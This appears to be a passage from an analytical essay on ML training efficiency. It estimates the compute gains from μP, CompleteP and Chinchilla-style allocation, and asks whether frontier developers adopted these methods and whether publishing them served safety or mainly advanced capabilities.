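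*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tested this on mixture-of-experts models. The team divided the network into four groups: the embeddings, the output layer, the hidden layers, and the router with its experts. Starting from the best global learning rate, they searched for the best rate for each group in turn. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 530 million of them active for each token, the best rate was about twice the global rate for the embeddings and about half for the output layer. But when the team trained the model on 120 billion tokens with these separate rates, the loss in the middle and late stages of training stayed within 0.01 of the loss with one global rate. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.056, a difference of 0.01 on a loss of about 2.1 is equivalent to at most a factor of 1.1 in compute.

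The team attributes this largely to QK-norm, a step in many recent models that normalizes the queries and keys before computing attention scores. With QK-norm, the scores in the team's SP models did not grow out of control as width increased. When the team removed QK-norm from the calculation, the growth that Yang and colleagues had reported came back. A 2022 transformer may have gained more from μP than a current one does, because newer designs already prevent some of the same problems.

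The same team's comparison of full hyperparameter transfer with its own fitted law covered this model as well as the 12-billion-parameter one, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law gave better benchmark results at both sizes. For the smaller model, the team then lowered the learning rate and trained on another 100 billion tokens of high-quality text:

| Benchmark | Transferred settings | Fitted law |
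|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.23% | 43.51% |
| CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese | 40.58% | 42.81% |

No final loss is available for the μP models, so these scores can't be converted into compute. The comparison is also between two complete procedures, not between SP and μP alone. To adjust the learning rate for training length, the team used the rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who had tested it only with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout the run. They warn that the rule might not suit other schedules. In the 2026 study, the learning rate was held constant for the first 500 billion tokens. A poor adjustment for length could therefore have made the transferred learning rate too high or too low, even if transfer across width worked perfectly. But developers have to make that adjustment, so the result is still evidence that a transferred setting can be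 worse than one extrapolated from a sweep.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that is more favourable to μP. It used an artificial regression task, which made it practical to search a dense grid of settings at every width. Settings copied unchanged from a network of width 48 got worse as the target network grew, while settings transferred by the μP rules stayed close to the best in the grid. The full search still usually found the best configuration. In this case, transfer avoided the decline caused by copying settings unchanged but did not improve on good tuning, which fits the larger studies.

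### Gains from extending the rules to depth

The best-documented saving comes from CompleteP, which *Don't be lazy* introduced to extend μP to deeper networks. The largest models in that study have about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The team varied the network from wide and shallow to narrow and deep while keeping its size about the same.

| Shape | Loss, μP | Loss, CompleteP | Compute saved | Gain |
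|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 (the best shape) | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% | 1.13 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% | 1.52 |

The last column gives 1/(1 − d), where d is the reported saving. The team estimated the savings from a power law fitted to three points, one for each model size. The points span a factor of 256 in compute, and the team uses the fit only to interpolate between them. At the best shape, average accuracy on downstream tests rose from 54.3% to 55.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 points for each, so the gain isn't limited to the loss.

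Smaller models trained ten times longer, on 200 tokens per parameter, also did better with CompleteP. Converting their losses with the exponent of 0.056 gives gains of 1.05 for 16 layers, 1.06 for 24, 1.15 for 63 and about 1.3 for 125. Across these and the two larger models, the gain rises steadily with the number of layers, as one would expect if μP's settings become less suitable as networks get deeper. If so, CompleteP would also be relevant to frontier models such as Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers.

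The baseline weakens that conclusion. The team tuned all its settings on a network with two layers and then transferred them to networks with up to 179. This puts ordinary μP at a disadvantage, because it has no rule for depth. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the proxy as many layers as the target, as Yang and colleagues did for GPT-3, and should then gain less than a factor of 1.13 from CompleteP at 32 layers. CompleteP would still let that developer tune on a shallower proxy, which takes less compute. A developer could therefore get some of the reported saving on the final run with ordinary μP, by spending more compute on tuning.

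Implementation details can also matter as much as the gain. The same study found that the alternative depth rule, with α = 1/2, needed 19.6% more compute than plain μP at the best shape, yet that rule did slightly better in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' largest model.

CompleteP also makes narrow, deep models more efficient to train. At 1.5 billion parameters, the width could fall to about 12 times the number of layers before the loss rose more than 1% above the best, compared with about 39 times under μP. Developers whose hardware has little memory may want such a model because the hardware can load one layer at a time. They could realistically save far more than 12%. But most developers keep the width near 100 times the number of layers, partly because deep models run more slowly.

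### Separate settings for each component

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared two sets of hyperparameters, each found by an extensive search on a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. One set used global values for the learning rate, weight decay, initial scale and Adam's constants. The other let these values vary by component type and depth. The global set is a stronger baseline than in most studies because it had its own search over the same kinds of settings.

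The small model had to train 2.3 times as long with the global settings as with the separate ones to reach the same loss. Most of the advantage came from using different settings for different types of component, though varying them by depth also helped. The separate settings still helped when transferred to a model with about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, but much less. The paper gives the gain as a factor of 1.32 in one place and as a "27% speed-up" in another. If the second figure means 27% higher speed, the factor is 1.27, and if it means 27% less training, it is 1.37. A factor of about 1.3 is a fair reading of all of them.

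This result seems to conflict with the mixture-of-experts study, in which separate learning rates gave a factor of at most 1.1, but the two searches were quite different. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned several hyperparameters for 13 types of component, whereas the other team tuned only the learning rate for four large groups. The mixture-of-experts model also trained on far more text per active parameter, about 230 tokens compared with 20.

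That difference in training length may matter a great deal. *Don't be lazy* found that the learning rate mattered much less for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with well-chosen batch sizes and weight decay, than in short runs of 300 million tokens. The team concludes that more tokens per parameter make a model less sensitive to its hyperparameters. Researchers usually demonstrate transfer in short experiments. If the trend continues beyond 20 tokens per parameter, those experiments overstate how much developers who train small models on very large amounts of text can gain from perfect settings.

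### The gains as compute multipliers

Each result in the table is the baseline's compute divided by the compute the better settings need. Figures marked with an asterisk were converted from losses.

| Change | Scale | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP for GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | OpenAI's 2020 settings, with a different attention scheme and precision | 1.6 to 2.6* |
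| μP for BERT-large | 350 million parameters | Nvidia's published settings | 1.3 to 1.4* |
| μP for BERT-base | 110 million parameters | Nvidia's published settings | 1.1 to 1.2* |
| Better learning rate only (Wen and colleagues) | about 100 million parameters | GPT-3's recipe | up to 2 |
| Best settings found by Li and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Rules from Kaplan and colleagues or DeepSeek | about 1.2* |
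| Best settings found by Li and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Step Law | 1.02* |
| CompleteP, best shape | 1.5 billion parameters, 32 layers | μP tuned on two layers | 1.13 |
| CompleteP, deepest shape | 1.5 billion parameters, 179 layers | μP tuned on two layers | 1.52 |
| Separate settings per component | 50 million parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | Tuned global settings | 2.3 |
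| The same settings after transfer | 1.3 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | Tuned global settings, also transferred | about 1.3 |
| Separate learning rates for four groups | 4 billion parameters (530 million active), 120 billion tokens | Best global learning rate | at most 1.1* |
| Full transfer with μP | 4 and 12 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | Fitted learning-rate law | below 1, size unknown |

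These factors can't be multiplied together. CompleteP's gain, for example, is measured against μP, and switching from GPT-3's recipe to CompleteP fixes many of the same problems that raising the learning rate would.

### What happens at larger scale?

The gain from separate component settings fell from 2.3 to about 1.3 as compute increased 420-fold. If the logarithm of the gain keeps falling to a third of its value with each 420-fold increase, the gain will be 1.10 at 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP and 1.03 at 3.6 × 10^25, about the budget of Llama 3 405B. If the gain instead falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, it will disappear at around 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, or whether the gain levels off. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the decline is a property of large models or results from imperfect transfer, which better rules might fix.

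Evidence from other optimizers suggests that imperfect transfer is at least part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* then showed that Muon, one of these optimizers, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when its learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size. With incorrect scaling, the advantage soon disappeared. Transfer may therefore save compute on the final run mainly by preserving the benefit of other improvements. Without it, a developer might abandon an improvement that worked on a small model because its benefit did not carry over to a large one.

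CompleteP's gain should persist or grow if developers build deeper models and tune them on shallow proxies. The gain over a badly tuned baseline could also grow, because a fixed error in a scaling rule has a larger effect the further a developer extrapolates. Kaplan and colleagues' formula is an extreme case, since it gives a learning rate of zero at 12 billion parameters. But frontier developers have enough compute to check their rules at intermediate sizes, and none would follow a rule that far.

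No published experiment compares μP with a carefully tuned alternative in a dense model anywhere near the frontier. For a developer in 2022 that extrapolated its settings from its own smaller runs, μP seems most likely to have cut the compute needed for the final run by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. The upper end corresponds to the error of the older published rules. For a developer that had kept GPT-3's settings, the factor could have been 1.5 or more, although a good learning-rate sweep would have achieved much of that reduction too.

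## Did frontier developers use these methods, and would they have found them anyway?

DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have described using Hoffmann and colleagues' methods to divide compute between model size and training data, so Chinchilla clearly changed how large developers train. The evidence that developers use μP is weaker. Several smaller developers have said they use it, but its use by OpenAI, Meta and xAI is inferred. Publishing the two methods probably saved frontier developers less compute than their gains suggest, because OpenAI helped develop μP and may have been planning to train on more text before DeepMind's paper appeared.

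### Tokens per parameter before and after Chinchilla

Until DeepMind published its results in March 2022, developers trained their largest language models on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla and the later models in the table below were trained on about 20 or more. But Meta's OPT-175B and the open model BLOOM, both released within four months of DeepMind's paper, still used only one or two.

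| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
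| Cerebras-GPT, largest model (Cerebras, 2023) | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Llama 3's token count is the training compute that Czech and colleagues cite divided by six times the number of parameters. PaLM appeared about a week after Chinchilla, so Google must have already trained it when Chinchilla came out.

The chip maker Cerebras gives the clearest account of using the Chinchilla ratio. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The team tested several ratios on the Pile and found that roughly 20 was best, as DeepMind had found on a different collection of text. They also point out that earlier open models had not aimed at efficient training. Each Pythia model, for example, was trained on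 about 300 billion tokens, whatever its size.

For Llama 3, Meta used DeepMind's parabola method but not its ratio. It applied the method to its own small models and extrapolated to the full budget. The extrapolation was somewhat off, but Meta was clearly trying to find the Chinchilla optimum for its own data. Czech and colleagues list other users of the method, including the self-driving car company Waymo. A published study doesn't prove that a company divided compute this way for its commercial models, though the link is direct for Llama 3.

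Llama 4 is harder to judge. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens and a largest model, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, it saw about 104 tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to dense models, in which every parameter is active, so it's unclear which ratio to use with their rule. Meta also trained the smaller Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's predictions, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover.

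OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. It also cites Hoffmann and colleagues to support the claim that loss follows a power law in compute, which Kaplan and colleagues had also found. It's reasonable to infer that a developer who knew the Chinchilla results in 2022 used them, but the citation doesn't show how OpenAI divided its compute budget between model size and training data.

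### Who uses μP?

Cerebras is again the best-documented case, and its experience was mixed. Dey and colleagues trained their main models, including the two largest, under standard parametrization (SP). They tuned a 40-million-parameter proxy under μP and transferred its settings only to a second set of five models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. All five used the same base learning rate of 0.006, while the SP models needed rates that fell from 0.0006 to 0.00012 as size increased. The transferred settings lowered the loss by 0.4% relative to the trend for the SP models. By Cerebras's own scaling law, an SP model with 2.7 billion parameters would need about 1.08 times as much compute to match that improvement. The SP settings came from earlier publications, so ordinary tuning might also have achieved some of this gain.

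Kosson and colleagues list other developers of openly documented models who have used variants of μP, including the teams behind MiniCPM and Falcon, the open research project LLM360, and Cohere, which sells its models commercially. Some of these organisations also continue to research the method. Chickering and colleagues, who extended μP to grouped-query attention in 2026, include staff from Cerebras and from the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

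Meta says, without naming μP, that it transfers hyperparameters using a technique it calls MetaP, which sets the learning rate and initial scale of each layer. It reports that the chosen settings transfer well across width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens. MetaP is probably derived from μP, since the names are similar and separate learning rates for each layer are central to μP. Meta has not published MetaP's rules or an estimate of the compute they save. The evidence for xAI comes second-hand from Kosson and colleagues, who write that the configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP.

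The evidence that OpenAI used μP on GPT-4 is circumstantial but fairly strong. *Tensor Programs V* had ten authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI credits all five for work on GPT-4's pretraining. Jakub Pachocki led both pretraining overall and its optimization, with Szymon Sidor as vice lead for optimization. David Farhi managed the optimization team, Nick Ryder led the work on architecture and data, and Igor Babuschkin contributed to optimization and architecture. The people who had tested μP on GPT-3 were therefore in a position to use it on GPT-4.

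They also faced the problem that μP was meant to solve. OpenAI writes that extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4, and that it therefore developed optimization methods that behave predictably across scales. To forecast GPT-4's final loss, it fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained by the same methodology with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If parameters and data grow equally, the largest of those models had about a hundredth of GPT-4's parameters, and between a tenth and a fifth of its width, depending on how depth changed. The best learning rate under SP can shift considerably over such a range, so OpenAI needed some rule for adjusting it.

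μP is not the only possible rule, however. In its discussion of predictable scaling, OpenAI doesn't cite *Tensor Programs V*. The μP paper appears in the introduction, in a block of 34 references on general progress in language models. That citation is weak evidence on its own, and the staff list is much better.

Other developers have chosen different methods. DeepSeek set its learning rate and batch size with power laws fitted to its own small runs. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports that its team rejected μP for models trained on records of user activity instead of text, because the team's usual scheme gave a lower loss at every size. Other variants of μP that the team tried did no better. The best learning rate did vary less under μP, by a factor of two between about 10 million and 500 million parameters, compared with a factor of five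 under the usual scheme.

It is also unclear how well hyperparameter transfer works in mixture-of-experts models. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, developers have used μP extensively in dense models but only experimentally in mixture-of-experts models. Meta used MetaP for Llama 4, its first mixture-of-experts family, which suggests that some form of transfer works there too.

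The table grades the evidence. A use is "stated" if the developer has described it and "inferred" if only indirect evidence supports it.

| Developer | Chinchilla's methods for allocation | μP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Stated | Unknown |
| Cerebras | Stated | Stated, up to 2.7 billion parameters |
| Meta | Stated for Llama 3, unknown for Llama 4 | Inferred for Llama 4 (transfer itself is stated) |
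| DeepSeek | Stated | Fitted laws instead, stated |
| OpenAI | Inferred for GPT-4 | Inferred for GPT-4 |
| xAI | Unknown | Inferred for Grok-2 |
| Developers of closed frontier models in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row covers most of the compute that matters now. Outsiders can't calculate how far a model is from the best division of compute between parameters and tokens without knowing both counts, or tell whether its developer used μP without knowing its learning rates and initial weights. Competitors may have converged on similar methods through publications and hiring, but that is a guess.

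### Would developers have found better allocation alone?

Publishing a method saves other developers only the compute they would have wasted before finding it, or an equally good substitute, themselves. DeepMind discovered the Chinchilla rule, so publication saved it no compute. For everyone else, the saving depends on how soon they would have noticed that their models needed more text.

OpenAI may have reached Chinchilla's conclusion first. At an online meetup in 2021, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more compute. The Decoder's article *OpenAI* bases this account on a LessWrong forum member's posted notes, which were later taken down at Altman's request.

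Using more compute to train a model of the same size means training it on more tokens. Suppose OpenAI had planned to use ten times GPT-3's compute on another model with 175 billion parameters. That model would have trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. The Epoch refit puts the best model size for that budget at 172 billion parameters, so OpenAI would have arrived almost exactly at the Chinchilla allocation on its own, and DeepMind's paper would have saved it nothing. If OpenAI had instead kept GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, it would have trained a model with about 550 billion parameters on 950 billion tokens. The best allocation would have matched that model's performance with about 1.6 times less compute, so the paper could have saved OpenAI more than a third of the budget.

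The tenfold increase is invented, and the report of Altman's remarks is weak evidence. He may have been thinking partly of the compute needed to run the model. According to the notes, he expected progress to come mainly from better data and algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, which doesn't obviously mean more text. He also said GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model accepts images, so OpenAI's plans changed after the meetup. Still, the remarks make it harder to assume that OpenAI would have kept making models larger at GPT-3's ratio.

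There is no similar sign from other developers. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were still training models with more than 100 billion parameters on 0.5 to 1.4 tokens per parameter. They had the compute to discover the problem, but apparently either had not run the right experiment or had not acted on the result.

Frontier developers would probably have corrected the ratio of tokens to parameters eventually. The errors in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were ordinary, and a developer that compared several model sizes at a fixed budget, each with a suitable learning-rate schedule, would have seen that smaller models did better. Developers also had a reason to prefer smaller models because they cost less to serve to users. Dey and colleagues advised future projects to take expected use into account, and noted that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had trained on about four times as many tokens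 as their own model of that size. That put LLaMA at roughly 80 tokens per parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio. Without DeepMind's paper, a delay of six months to two years seems plausible, but there isn't enough evidence for a narrower estimate.

### Would they have found μP?

OpenAI didn't have to wait for μP to be published. Microsoft's announcement, *µTransfer*, describes testing the method in collaboration with OpenAI's researchers. *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presented the method at NeurIPS, and has the same ten authors as the better-known version of March 2022. Publication therefore saved OpenAI no compute, but the collaboration may have saved some if OpenAI would otherwise have taken longer to find a reliable way of scaling its settings. OpenAI was already working on the problem, since Kaplan and colleagues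 had published a rule for the learning rate in 2020.

Other developers could have used one of several substitutes for μP, even if they had never heard of it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that a single change to the embedding layer's learning rate in SP makes its settings transfer about as well as those of μP. Kosson and colleagues get much of μP's benefit by combining a stronger warmup with the right form of weight decay. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents fitted power laws, such as the Step Law, as another way to set hyperparameters at scale.

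This argument relies on hindsight. The researchers who found the simpler substitutes started from μP and looked for the parts that mattered. In 2022, a developer without μP might have tried many other changes before trying the embedding layer. But fitted laws don't depend on μP, and DeepSeek showed that a capable developer could train competitive models with them. So publishing μP probably saved less compute on frontier runs than the gain from μP itself, which was already modest.

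### A twofold gain that arrives six months early

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP a year on final training runs, spread evenly over the year. A competitor publishes a method with a gain of 2, which the developer would have discovered alone six months later. During those six months, the developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to get results that would have taken 10^25 with the old method, so the publication adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. After that it adds nothing, because the developer would have had the method anyway.

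Over a period of T years, a method with gain κ that arrives τ years early multiplies the developer's total effective compute by

κT/(κT − (κ − 1)τ),

provided that T is at least τ and the physical budget is constant. For the first year, this gives 2/(2 − 0.5), or 1.33. If the budget grows, the factor falls faster, because the early months account for less of the total. The last column uses the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

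| Period after publication | Constant budget | Budget growing 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 2 years | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 5 years | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Real developers spread their training unevenly over time. A developer gets the full factor of 2 on its one large run if it starts that run during the six months, and no benefit if it starts a month after they end. If it starts one such run a year, at a random time, it has a 50% chance of benefiting.

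The early gain also lets the developer train a given model about six months sooner, since a factor of 2 equals about six months of growth in compute. This lead lasts until the developer would have found the method itself. It could matter a great deal commercially, or in a race between developers, even though the effect on total compute over several years is small.

Publishing a method can also save other developers the work of discovering it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, and a developer that trusts their result doesn't have to repeat that work. In practice, large developers repeat much of it, as Meta did for Llama 3, because the best split of compute between model size and training tokens depends on the dataset. They still learn from the paper that the experiment is worth running and how to run it.

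### Did this work make AI safer or only more capable?

Some researchers defend work on scaling by arguing that it makes training predictable, and that developers can manage a model's risks better if they know roughly what it will be able to do. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-4, writing that knowing a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. It also hopes such forecasts become a common goal in the field.

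OpenAI supported the argument with two forecasts. Shortly after training began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately. It also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each group. These predictions were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

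These results show that a developer can forecast loss and some abilities closely related to it. They provide much less evidence about forecasting the abilities that matter most for safety. To predict success on a programming problem, OpenAI needed smaller models that could solve it at least occasionally, so its method could not predict a dangerous ability that appears only in the largest model.

μP's developers described its purpose differently. Microsoft wrote that the method could accelerate research on enormous networks such as GPT-3 and its possible successors. *Tensor Programs V* lists better performance, faster tuning, a single search for a whole family of models, better use of hardware and an easier move from small experiments to large ones. It also claims to make scaling more reliable, in the sense that wider models consistently train better. In slides on the paper, Greg Yang compared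 large pretrained models to the Manhattan Project and the space program, where tests were so expensive that they required extensive calculation beforehand. He asked how to train large models "reliably and optimally", which a developer can do whether or not the models are safe to use.

OpenAI says it wanted training to scale predictably mainly because tuning a model of GPT-4's size wasn't feasible. In its discussion of scaling, it describes no case in which a forecast led it to delay or change a model for safety reasons. It also withheld its training methods partly because of competition, which suggests that it considered them commercially valuable.

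The Chinchilla allocation contributes almost nothing to predictability, because a developer can forecast loss under any fixed rule for dividing compute, even a wasteful one. Its direct effect is a better model for the same compute. μP is more likely to help with prediction, because badly scaled settings scatter models around the trend used for forecasting. Dey and colleagues saw substantial scatter among their SP models and turned to μP to reduce it. But their 13-billion-parameter SP model still finished within 0.5% of the loss they had projected from smaller ones, so useful forecasts were possible without μP.

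On this evidence, both results mainly advanced capabilities. Better training made models more capable automatically, but any safety benefit depended on developers forecasting the right abilities and acting on the forecasts. If OpenAI would have found similar methods within months anyway, publishing them did little to speed up OpenAI's progress or make its models more predictable. Publication most clearly helped developers such as Cerebras, which openly used both methods on models far smaller than those at the frontier.
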